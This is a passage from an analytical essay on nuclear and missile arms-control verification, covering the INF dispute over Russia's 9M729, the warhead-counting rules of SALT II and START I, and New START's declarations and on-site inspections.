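The M-11's declared payload was 300 kg above the limit, so its user could reduce the payload to gain range and end up over both limits. The Iskander-E's declared warhead weight and range, by contrast, are both below the limits. Adding weight to reach 500 kg would shorten its range further, and removing weight to reach 300 km would take its payload further below 500 kg. On the declared figures it stays out of Category I, provided that fuzes and other parts of the payload do not add much to the warhead's weight. With a lighter warhead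 it might well exceed 300 km and so fall under the case-by-case review that applies to missiles of that range with any payload.

To place such a missile in Category I, a government would have to show that the declared figures understate what the design can do. A range of 280 or 290 km is not enough to show this, because the manufacturer may have built a smaller motor or tank to stay within the rules, in which case the threshold has worked as intended. The concern is a missile that has the hardware to fly farther, but whose range the seller has limited with software or a smaller fuel load, or has simply understated.

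One sign of this is that the seller's own forces have a longer-range version. CSIS's *Russia to Deploy Avangard, S-350 Vityaz, and Iskander-M in 2019* gives the Iskander-M, which the Russian army uses, a range of 500 km. That was the INF Treaty's floor, and the export model's published range was just below the export regime's limit. Military needs alone are unlikely to have produced both numbers. A buyer's neighbours cannot tell from the brochure whether the export model has different hardware or only different settings.

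A second sign is a range that rises soon after the limit stops applying. India joined the export regime in June 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a BrahMos with a range of about 450 km. Nine months is a short time to increase a missile's range by more than half, so the earlier version could probably already fly farther than its stated range. Russia may now be doing something similar with the Iskander. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia wants its ballistic missiles to reach west of Ukraine* that, according to a Ukrainian lawmaker, Russia is extending the missile's range to 1,000 km. The claim comes from one side in a war, and a missile modified that much might have little in common with the 2019 version.

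South Korea provides the clearest record, because the missile guidelines it agreed with the United States in 1979 set a range limit that was raised in 2001 and 2012. The ranges of its Hyunmoo missiles rose with the limit, with successive models at 180 km, 300 km and 800 km. The guidelines also capped the payload at 500 kg.

The 2012 revision let South Korea trade range for payload. Its missiles could carry 500 kg to 800 km, about one tonne to 550 km, or two tonnes to 300 km. A sliding scale like this suits the physics better than a single pair of numbers, since the same rocket can carry a lighter payload farther. The scale lasted until November 2017, when the two presidents agreed to remove the payload limit. South Korea went on to develop a missile with a two-tonne warhead.

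The South Korean missiles were legal at every stage, and the country had no reason to hide that it was designing to the limit. Their history shows that a limit can shape what engineers build, so raising it is likely to lead to missiles designed to the new limit, even if nobody had planned them before.

### The dispute over Russia's 9M729

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles started at a range of 500 km and did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A state developing a naval cruise missile may want to test it from land first because that is easier, so the treaty made an exception. A cruise missile that was not meant for use on land did not count as ground-launched if the state launched it from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for tests and look different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

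The United States accused Russia of using this exception as cover. The fullest public account is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from late 2018. Coats said that Russia began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. It had completed the test programme by 2015.

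Each series of flights could pass as legal on its own, because the long flights looked like tests of a naval missile and the short flights stayed under the limit. If both series used the same missile, the mobile launcher made it ground-launched and the long flights showed its range. As The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains, the 9M729 would have broken the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a mobile launcher. How far Russia flew it from that launcher didn't matter, because the treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before its fuel ran out.

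The American case therefore rested on identifying one missile in two sets of tests, and the evidence for that was secret. The State Department declared Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. At first, outsiders could not tell what the finding meant. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written in 2014, raised the possibility that analysts had disagreed about the missile's capability or that the early tests had been short. Coats's later account explains the delay better, since a deliberate split between two launchers would have taken time to piece together.

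Coats also said that Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its designation, and then insisted that the missile could not reach the banned ranges. Russia kept asking for more information about the tests, which he interpreted as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected them. A common difficulty with treaties that depend on national technical means is that the accuser may have good tracking data but be unwilling to publish it, because doing so would reveal what its sensors can do.

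On 23 January 2019, ten days before an American deadline, Russia presented its case to foreign military attachés and journalists at a park outside Moscow. American officials reportedly stayed away. Russia displayed a launcher and the 9M729 missile's transport container, according to TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. The launcher held four missiles, twice as many as the launcher for the older 9M728.

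Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the 9M729 had a maximum range of 480 km. According to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*, he said that a larger warhead and a new guidance system made the missile heavier than the 9M728 and shortened its range by 10 km. He also said that the factory loaded only enough fuel to keep the range within the treaty limit, and that troops could not add more. Russia said it had fired the missile to its maximum range during an exercise in September 2017, and that it flew less than 480 km.

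The United States dismissed the event. Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty* reports that Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, had already turned down a static display because it would give no evidence of the missile's range. The American embassy in Moscow said that Russia had controlled the briefing and could alter any technical detail, according to TASS's *US believes that Russia tested 9M729 missile for range beyond 500 km*.

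Thompson was right about the display. A visitor looking at a closed container can estimate the missile's length and diameter, but not the volume of its tank, the amount of fuel in it or how fast the engine burns it. The range Russia claimed for the missile was only 20 km below the floor. If range grows roughly in line with fuel, about 4 percent more fuel would have brought the missile to 500 km, a difference nobody could detect from outside.

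The 2017 flight did not answer the question either, even if Russia described it accurately. It was evidence of demonstrated range, which the treaty used for ballistic missiles but not for cruise missiles. Matveyevsky's point about fuel was closer to the treaty's test, which measured a cruise missile's range to "fuel exhaustion" but did not specify whether the tank had to be full. The export regime closes this gap by assuming a full tank, so carrying less fuel does not reduce a missile's range under its definition.

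Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, notes that a cutaway diagram at the briefing showed the 9M729 with virtually the same engine and fuel tank as the 9M728, and about half a metre of extra length for the warhead and guidance. He attached more importance to General Matveyevsky's statement that every surface-to-surface missile fired from the Kapustin Yar test site between 2008 and 2014, apart from strategic missiles, had flown less than the treaty limit. This contradicted the American account of long flights from a fixed launcher.

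Podvig argued that the United States should now say exactly which part of the statement was false. He saw one possible loophole, since Russia's table of launches did not include naval missiles and the general's phrase may not have covered them. His demand was reasonable, because dates and tracking data for the long flights would have let other governments judge the accusation for themselves. Russia could also have let inspectors measure the tank and engine or watch a missile fly until its fuel ran out. Neither side had a right to such checks by then, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

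In October 2025, after the treaty had collapsed, Ukraine's foreign minister accused Russia of firing 9M729s at Ukraine. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said that one launched on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since 21 August and that analysts reviewed images of debris marked 9M729.

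In 2019, Russia said the missile's tank and engine limited its range to 480 km. A flight of 1,200 km is two and a half times that. If the Ukrainian figure is correct, it strongly supports the American view of the design. It does not prove what range the missiles displayed in 2019 had, because Russia had six years without treaty limits in which to change the missile.

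## Counting hidden warheads by missile type

Test flights left room for argument about a missile's range but gave better evidence of how many warheads it could carry. During a test, the missile releases its reentry vehicles one after another, and the other side's radars can track them. American and Soviet negotiators therefore used a small number of tests to decide how to count every missile of the same type.

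### SALT II and two mixed missile fields

The 1972 agreements limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads, partly because of what the two sides could monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). SALT II added a lower cap of 1,200 launchers per side for missiles with MIRVs, including no more than 820 for ICBMs. To check these limits, each side had to know which of the other's launchers held missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had flown four missile types both with MIRVs and with a single reentry vehicle, and a closed silo looks the same with either version inside.

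Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, a missile type counted as MIRVed once its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if it had also flown with only one. If a launcher contained or launched such a missile, that launcher and all others of its type counted as MIRV launchers, except those used only for tests and training. An owner therefore could not exempt a silo from the limit by saying that it held the single-warhead version.

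The rule was hardest to apply at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. All 180 of their launchers were of the kind that American analysts associated with the SS-19, a missile with MIRVs. But intelligence indicated that some held the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, and there was no hard evidence of the mix. In September 1976, Iklé reported in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the Soviets had offered to count every launcher of the three MIRVed ICBM types except those in the two fields. The Soviet negotiators wanted special treatment for the fields because, they said, more of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them.

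SALT II counted all 180 launchers anyway. If the Soviet statement was true and the mix had not changed by 1979, the rule overcounted by at least 91 launchers. That was a large error, but the Soviet Union had ample room under the limit of 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. It had 576 in November 1978, according to data agreed by the two sides and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. An exemption would have been riskier for the United States, because the Soviet Union could have moved SS-19s into the exempt silos without any visible change.

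SALT II capped the number of reentry vehicles on each type of missile but did not limit the total number of warheads. Within its MIRV limits, a launcher for a missile with three reentry vehicles counted the same as a launcher for a missile with ten. START I was the first of these treaties to limit the total number of warheads, so it needed a warhead count for every missile.

### How START I gave each missile a number

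Article III of the *START Treaty*, in the State Department's text, has separate rules for old and new missile types. For types that existed in 1991, the parties listed the warhead numbers in a data memorandum attached to the treaty. They had agreed on nearly all of these numbers at a summit in December 1987.

The parties negotiated these numbers rather than measuring them. The memorandum attributed three warheads to each Minuteman III, the number deployed, although the missile had been tested with seven. At seven each, 500 Minuteman IIIs would have counted as 3,500 warheads instead of 1,500. The count for the Soviet SS-11 was even more generous. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but the parties counted each missile as one warhead because all three vehicles fell around the same target.

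In exchange for having each missile type counted at a fixed number of warheads, the owner agreed not to test or deploy a missile of that type with more reentry vehicles than that number, and not to raise the number later. Inspectors could look at selected missiles to confirm that they carried no more.

The treaty defined a new type of missile by listed measurements, and counted each missile of that type as carrying the most reentry vehicles its owner had flown on it in any one test. A missile with MIRVs has a device, usually called a bus, that turns to aim each reentry vehicle before releasing it. To get a lower count, an owner could practise ten of these manoeuvres while releasing only four reentry vehicles, and then claim to have tested the missile with four.

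START I prevented this by counting simulated releases as real ones. If a missile released four reentry vehicles and its bus went through the release procedure six more times, the missile counted as having flown with ten. To keep decoys out of the count, the missile's owner had to release them by a procedure that looked different from the one used for reentry vehicles.

A rule based on tests must also specify whose tests count. Britain buys the American Trident II submarine missile and may load it as it likes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, American negotiators insisted that British tests would not change the number of warheads counted on American Trident IIs, but conceded that any missile launched from American soil would count as American. The Soviet side accepted these assurances, so a British submarine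 could have tested the same design with more warheads without affecting the American total.

### The 40 percent floor

Even when simulated releases are counted, an owner can keep a large missile's warhead count low by testing it with very few reentry vehicles. START I therefore set a minimum count based on throw-weight. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle the owner had flown on that type, rounded down.

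Take a hypothetical new missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg, whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 150 kg.

1. Forty percent of 1,200 kg is 480 kg.
2. Dividing 480 by 150 gives 3.2.
3. Rounding down gives a floor of three warheads.

The missile counts as carrying the number of reentry vehicles its owner has tested it with, subject to a floor of three. If the owner has tested it with two, it therefore counts as three, but the floor has no effect on a missile tested with five.

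The American commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains the choice of 40 percent. On modern missiles, reentry vehicles take up roughly half of the throw-weight, and the bus, its fuel and the guidance equipment take up most of the rest. The Soviet Union argued that some of its designs were less efficient and insisted on 40 percent so that the rule would never overcount, which made an undercount possible. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and a 100 kg reentry vehicle, the floor is four at 40 percent but would be five at 50 percent, so an owner with 100 such missiles might have room for 100 uncounted warheads.

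An owner could also lower the floor by testing only heavy reentry vehicles. With a 300 kg reentry vehicle, the same calculation gives 1.6, and the floor falls to one. But once the number was set, the treaty barred the owner from testing reentry vehicles on the missile that were light enough to raise it. The owner could therefore exploit the lower floor only by deploying a combination of missile and warheads that it had never flown.

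The floor did not automatically apply to a front section of "a fundamentally new design" with several reentry vehicles. The parties would have to agree on a rule for it, and until they did, the tested number would apply. Because this exception could have been used to avoid the floor, they limited each side to two such missile types. They also agreed that a front section was not fundamentally new if it had a bus that released reentry vehicles one by one toward different aim points, so the ordinary MIRV design did not qualify for the exception.

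The wording has a small flaw. The rule uses the nearest integer "that is smaller than the result", so a result of exactly four, as for a missile with a throw-weight of 1,500 kg and a 150 kg reentry vehicle, would give a floor of three. A drafter who wants ordinary rounding down can write "the largest integer not greater than the result".

### The bomber discount

START I was much less strict with bombers. It counted each of the first 150 American heavy bombers carrying long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, but it let them carry twice as many.

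| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise-missile bombers at the discounted rate | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Maximum cruise missiles per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Total warheads counted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Total the bombers could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| Possible uncounted warheads | 1,500 | 1,440 |

The American figure of 3,000 is an upper limit. The B-52G carried 12 cruise missiles, and the B-52H carried either 12 or 20. If all 150 bombers had carried 12, the total would have been 1,800 cruise missiles, and the undercount would have been only 300.

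Beyond the first 150 or 180, each cruise-missile bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles that any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped to carry. A 151st bomber that was a B-52H would have counted as 20 warheads even if it carried only 12, unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. Nuclear bombers without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead each, however many bombs or short-range missiles they carried.

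The usual justification for the discount was that bombers are less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, must get past air defences and can turn back, while a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. A rule that counts fewer warheads on a bomber than it can carry encourages each side to move more of its warheads from missiles to slower bombers.

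The argument also suited the United States, which had 574 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 156 in the 1978 data. Soviet negotiators objected that the rule undercounted American cruise missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the stricter rule for bombers beyond the first 150 was a compromise to address this concern. The final numbers allowed both sides almost the same number of uncounted warheads, which probably did more than any argument about stability to make the discount acceptable.

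### Downloading

Under attribution, taking warheads off a missile did not automatically lower the number counted for it. The exception was downloading, in which the owner reduced the number of warheads on all or some of its missiles of one type and the attributed number fell too. This let a state meet a warhead limit without scrapping missiles and submarines it had already paid for.

A state that removed warheads from its missiles could later put them back, because the missiles could still lift them and START I did not require the warheads to be destroyed. The parties therefore allowed each side to subtract no more than 1,250 removed warheads from its count. A state that restored all of them would have exceeded the 6,000 limit by about a fifth, which is serious but much less than the doubling that unrestricted downloading might have allowed.

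Other conditions dealt with more specific risks.

| Condition | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|
| A reduction of no more than four warheads per missile | A missile with a very low count keeps enough lifting power to carry many more |
| A new platform for the reentry vehicles on every downloaded Minuteman III, and on other types if the reduction is more than two | The owner quickly bolts warheads back onto empty mounting points |
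| Separate bases for ICBMs of the same type with different numbers, and separate oceans for submarines | The owner passes off a fully loaded missile as one with a higher attributed number |
| No downloading of heavy ICBMs | The missiles with the most lifting power become the largest hidden reserve |
| No downloading of new types | The owner designs a missile with spare room and then declares a low number |
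| No new ICBM with more warheads than the owner's lowest downloaded ICBM, and the same for submarine missiles | The owner uses the room it has gained under the limit for new missiles with many warheads |

The last condition did not apply to reductions on the Minuteman III or the Soviet SS-N-18, for which the parties had special arrangements. Each side could download only two other types, by no more than 500 warheads in total.

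Separate bases were probably the most useful condition because inspectors could apply it easily. If every missile at a base has the same attributed number of warheads, any missile with an extra reentry vehicle is a violation. At a mixed base, inspectors would first have to establish which type of missile they were looking at.

The rule on new platforms was much weaker. The treaty did not define a platform, and the negotiators never worked out exactly what the owner had to destroy. Each side could decide for itself, and the other had no right to check. The rule would still have slowed a state that complied, since that state would have needed different hardware to restore the old load, but it offered little protection against a state that kept its old platforms in storage.

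The parties' handling of the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, shows how much they were willing to take on trust. In 1987 they attributed seven warheads to it. In late 1990 the Soviet Union said that it had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms for seven, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter. The United States accepted three as the attributed number, but counted the reduction of four warheads per missile against the Soviet downloading allowance. Even if the letter was wrong, the hidden reserve would fall within the 1,250 warheads that the United States had already agreed to tolerate.

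Downloading became more attractive as the limits fell. START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have expanded the right to download missiles. According to an American explanation reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, this would have let the United States make its reductions cheaply by downloading Trident and Minuteman III missiles, and let Russia download 105 of its 170 SS-19s.

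### Overcounts, undercounts and incentives

The American totals for January 2005, from the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005), show the rules working together.

| American forces | Number deployed | Warheads counted for each | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 500 | 2.4 on average | 1,200 |
| Peacekeeper ICBM | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Trident I | 144 | 6 | 864 |
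| Trident II | 288 | 8 | 2,304 |
| Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 95 | 10 | 950 |
| Other heavy bombers | 148 | 1 | 148 |
| Total | 1,225 | | 5,966 |

The Minuteman III average reflects downloading. It fits a force of 350 missiles with three warheads each and 150 with one. The overall total is only 34 below the limit of 6,000, but it is a poor measure of how many weapons the United States had ready to use.

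The Trident II line was probably too high. According to the Arms Control Association, most Trident IIs, perhaps all, carried fewer than eight warheads by the time New START was signed in 2010. The United States had removed more warheads than the downloading rules let it subtract from the count. If the 288 missiles had carried five each, for example, they would have held 1,440 warheads, and the count would have been 864 too high. The bomber line could be too low by even more, since 95 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would carry 1,900, or 950 more than the count. In that case the two errors would nearly cancel, and the total would be close to correct only by chance.

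An undercount is more dangerous than an overcount. When a treaty counts a missile at eight warheads and it carries five, the owner can add three without exceeding the limit, but the other side has already allowed for them. Counting missiles at full capacity therefore protects against rapid reloading that satellites cannot detect. An undercount lets the owner load extra warheads without breaking any rule, so the other side has to plan for weapons that the agreed total leaves out.

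Overcounting is a problem too, because it discourages restraint. Once a government has used its downloading allowance, it gets no credit for removing more warheads from the missiles it keeps, so it might as well leave them full or scrap some of them. New START removed this problem by counting the actual warheads on deployed missiles, though it still counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017).

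The rules also discouraged states from testing a missile with more reentry vehicles than they planned to deploy on it. One flight of a new missile with eight reentry vehicles would make every missile of that type count as eight, even if the state planned to deploy only four on each. This restraint mattered because a military is unlikely to rely on a load it has never flown. It worked less well for older missiles such as the Minuteman III, because engineers had already flown it with seven reentry vehicles and learned what they needed to know.

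### Reliance on open flight tests

The method could work only if each side knew what happened during the other's tests. Radar can track objects as they separate, but it may not distinguish a decoy from a reentry vehicle or show that a bus has simulated a release. The best evidence comes from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground in flight. Engineers need these data to check whether their design works, and the other side can pick up the same signal.

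Acceleration is especially useful for counting the objects a bus releases. If a bus and its load weigh 1,000 kg and the bus releases a 100 kg reentry vehicle, the remaining 900 kg will accelerate about 11 percent faster under the same thrust. Analysts can count these increases to find how many objects the bus released, and use the size of each increase to estimate the object's weight. Repeated aiming manoeuvres with no loss of weight suggest simulated releases. The same measurements help analysts estimate throw-weight, which they need to apply the 40 percent floor.

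START I therefore required each side to broadcast all the measurements it made on board during a flight test and barred it from encrypting or jamming them. The treaty also barred sending the data on narrow radio beams that only the owner's receivers could pick up, or recording them in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting them. Within 50 days the owner had to hand over tapes of the data and the information needed to read them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, this material included the times at which the missile released each reentry vehicle and a profile of its acceleration.

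The parties wanted to keep some warhead data secret, so they allowed limited encryption or encapsulation on up to 11 flights a year. These exceptions did not cover the data most important for counting warheads. An owner could encrypt measurements from a reentry vehicle only after it had separated from the bus or the final stage, and could never encrypt data about how the bus or the stages worked. It also could not send the bus and stage data through the reentry vehicle's transmitter, where looser rules would have let it hide them.

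The treaty still left a gap, because it required each side to share whatever it measured but let each side decide what to measure. A state that took no measurements relevant to acceleration still had to supply a profile, but could base it on its engineers' estimates. The American commentary described this as unlikely, presumably because a state that flies an expensive missile wants to know how it performed. If it did happen, the other side would have had to check the estimates against its own radar tracks.

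## Counting declared warheads and checking them on site

New START, which the United States and Russia agreed in 2010, counted the reentry vehicles actually on deployed missiles, rather than using flight tests to decide how many warheads each missile counted for. Each side declared its numbers, and the other side's inspectors checked a small sample. The totals were much more accurate than under START I, but only while both sides kept supplying data and admitting inspectors.

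### What each side declared

Under the new rule, two missiles of the same type could count as different numbers of warheads. A Trident II with four warheads and another with five added nine to the American total, whereas START I would have attributed eight to each, for a total of 16. Pifer (2010) explains in *New START* that the change mattered most to the United States because its navy loaded different numbers of warheads on its Tridents.

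Twice a year, each side declared its total number of warheads, with separate figures for ICBMs, submarine missiles and each base. Only warheads on deployed missiles counted, so each side also had to report within five days when it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one. If a submarine unloaded its 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, before an overhaul, the total fell by 64, although nobody had dismantled a warhead.

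Data from flight tests became less important, and the two sides exchanged them for no more than five launches a year.

### One inspection, step by step

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. Only these checked the number of warheads on missiles. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. They also confirmed that the inspected side had converted or destroyed weapons as it claimed.

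New START allowed fewer inspections than START I, but each Type One inspection covered what had previously taken two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. American inspectors also had only 35 Russian facilities to inspect, compared with about 70 under START I.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the procedure in detail. At a missile base, it worked as follows.

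1. **Choice of base.** The inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice before its team landed. The team, of up to ten people, then had four hours to name the base it wanted to visit.
2. **Freeze.** Within an hour of that choice, the host had to stop moving missiles and large containers off the base. It also had to keep silo doors and submarine hatches shut and leave the missiles' front sections alone.
3. **Check on numbers present.** The host stated how many deployed missiles were at the base. If fewer than half of a base's ICBMs or 30 percent of its submarine missiles were there, the team could pick another site or go home without using up an inspection.
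4. **Declaration of loads.** The host took the team to the base within 24 hours and gave it a written list of the number of reentry vehicles on each missile.
5. **Choice of missile.** After a briefing of no more than an hour, the team leader chose one missile.
6. **Opening the launcher.** For a silo, inspectors could confirm the location with a satellite navigation receiver. They watched the crew open the launcher, normally from within 50 metres, and checked that nobody brought in or took away reentry vehicles.
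7. **Covers.** The crew could prepare the front section out of sight and cover each reentry vehicle to protect its design. The covers could not obscure how many there were.
8. **Count.** Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. Inspectors counted the bumps under the covers and compared the result with the list.

The order of these steps made cheating risky. The host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one the team would choose, and the freeze prevented it from changing the loads in the meantime.

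An extra bump could be a decoy or an instrument rather than an undeclared warhead. The host had to satisfy the inspectors that the object was not nuclear, and could do so by letting them use a neutron detector. The inspectors took two readings and compared the average with a figure derived from the background radiation. If the average was no higher, they recorded the object as non-nuclear and did not count it.

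If the mismatch remained, the team leader could record an ambiguity in the inspection report, the host could add its explanation, and both signed. The inspectors did not rule on whether the host had broken the treaty. Either government could then raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for settling such questions.

### What ten inspections could show

Bryan Smith, a former congressional intelligence staffer who had analysed the treaty for senators, argued in *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020) that the sample was far too small. He wrote that ten inspections a year covered only 2 to 3 percent of the force. Even if inspectors found a missile with too many warheads, they could not infer that the whole force carried more than 1,550.

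The warhead total came from the declarations, so inspectors had to test whether the declarations were honest, not measure the whole force. Suppose a state with 445 missiles hid two extra warheads on each of 45 of them, or 90 in all. If ten inspections a year each checked a missile picked at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry would be about 65 percent in one year and 88 percent over two. If the state cheated on only four missiles, the chance would be about 9 percent a year.

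The real odds were lower, since inspectors also visited bomber bases and could not reach submarines at sea. Even so, the sample was a reasonable deterrent to large-scale cheating, and a country would have gained little by cheating on a few missiles.

Smith's objection to the missing limit on capacity is stronger. A state could legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one and keep the rest in storage. START I had restricted such reserves through its attributed numbers and downloading rules. Under New START, an accurate count on the day of an inspection could still give little idea of how many warheads the force could carry a few months later.

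### Why each bomber counted as one

Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. If the negotiators had applied the missile rule, every bomber would have counted as carrying zero warheads, even though crews could load weapons stored at or near the base. They therefore agreed on a fixed number: "One nuclear warhead shall be counted for each deployed heavy bomber" (treaty text, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

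The negotiators thus kept attribution for bombers after abandoning it for missiles. The American commentary justifies the low number with the old argument that bombers are too slow for a first strike. Pifer calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary", which seems fair, since it is unrelated to how many weapons a bomber can carry. Inspectors at an air base could check three bombers for weapons, but a bomber carrying several still counted as one warhead.

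The undercount could be large in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, and that crews could load the hundreds already stored at bomber bases within days or weeks.

### How far the rule moved the totals

The first New START figures are for 5 February 2011, the day the treaty took effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported that Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had 1,800 on 882.

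Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* separates missile warheads from what he called "fake" bomber weapons. Russia had 76 deployed bombers, each counted as one warhead, which left 1,461 warheads on its missiles. Subtracting the 144 American bombers in the same way left 1,656 warheads on American missiles.

Russia had an average of 3.3 warheads on each of its 445 missiles, while the United States had 2.2 on each of its 738. Kristensen thought the Russian figure supported a long-held suspicion that Russia normally loaded its missiles to capacity. The United States loaded its missiles below capacity, so it benefited more from a rule that counted actual loads.

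The American total had been more than 5,900 in the last START I data, from July 2009. It fell by about 4,100 in 19 months, but disarmament accounted for very little of the drop.

| American warheads | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| START I count, July 2009 | 5,900 |
| Actually deployed in 2009, according to Pifer | 2,200 |
| On missiles or stored at bomber bases in early 2011, according to Kristensen | 1,950 |
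| New START count, February 2011 | 1,800 |

The gap between the number of warheads counted under START I and the number the United States had deployed at the time accounts for about 3,700 of the fall. Another 150 came from counting each bomber as one warhead instead of counting the weapons stored at its base. That leaves about 250 warheads that the United States may actually have withdrawn from its deployed force, or 6 percent of the apparent reduction. These estimates are rounded, but the counting rule clearly accounts for nearly all of the change.

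The Russian count also dropped sharply, from almost 3,900 in 2009. Pifer reports that most analysts put Russia's actual deployed force at 2,600 to 2,700 warheads at the time, so START I had also overcounted Russia's warheads, but by a smaller margin.

The new totals were more accurate, but the public received less detail. Kristensen complained that the first release contained only six numbers, whereas START I had produced extensive tables. The two governments still exchanged the details. Each could publish its own data, but needed the other's agreement to publish any of the other's data beyond the overall totals. Countries outside the treaty, including any that might later join a similar one, could no longer see which missiles made up the Russian count.

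### What remained after access ended

The method failed in stages. The two sides agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*), but they continued to exchange declarations. For almost three years, each side received exact numbers from the other but could not check them on site.

In 2022 Russia refused to let inspections restart, complaining that its inspectors lacked equal access to American sites. It then canceled a November meeting of the consultative commission, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia declared 1,549 warheads in 2022, one below the limit, according to *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a study by GAO, the congressional audit office.

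In January 2023 the United States could still make a fairly firm judgment about Russia's warhead count. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the State Department thought Russia was likely under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it stopped sending declarations and notifications. In March the United States stopped sharing its own data, and in June it stopped sending notifications. American analysts then had only satellites and other intelligence, along with Russia's last declaration, which was becoming outdated.

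In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (January 2025), the State Department could still conclude with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded them in 2024. The department also thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of that year.

A force that close to its limit can exceed it through routine maintenance. If Russia had 1,549 warheads deployed and a submarine carrying 64 returned to service, the total would rise to 1,613 unless Russia removed warheads elsewhere. The treaty's notifications would have revealed such changes. Without them, analysts might see the submarine leave port but would have to estimate how many warheads it and the rest of the force carried.

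Restoring access would have helped, but the State Department acknowledged that inspections, declarations and notifications together would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

Outside estimates also cannot establish whether Russia exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2025 Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 1,718. That higher figure is not evidence of a violation, because it probably includes weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not count.

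### Whether attribution would have held up better

If New START had attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, American analysts could have kept counting after Russia stopped cooperating. They would have multiplied that number by the number of launchers of each type they saw from space, which is the method Smith wants to restore. The total would have changed only when Russia added or removed whole missiles, so it would have been much easier to tell whether Russia slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024.

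That advantage depends on the number attributed. START I attributed three warheads to the Minuteman III, which could carry more, so the count relied on inspections. Without them, an attributed number like this is no more reliable than a declared one. An attributed number is reliable without inspections only if it is the most the missile can carry, because the owner then cannot add warheads beyond it.

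Mobile missiles would still have been a problem. Smith accepts that satellites cannot count them with confidence, and START I relied on American monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory, which is also a form of access. Morić and Korda suggest painting satellite-readable codes on mobile launchers, which would need the owner's cooperation but no foreign visitors.

Attribution would probably have degraded less than declaration for missiles in silos and submarines, but not much less for mobile ones. Pifer estimated in 2010 that the United States could reduce to 1,550 warheads and still deploy perhaps more than 3,000 within months. Because attribution would have counted that force at full capacity, negotiators would also have had to set a much higher limit, around 3,000, or persuade the United States to scrap many of its missiles.

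Declaration gives more accurate counts than attribution, but it requires more access, including regular data exchanges and inspections. A drafter's choice between them depends mainly on how much access the parties are likely to keep during a serious dispute.

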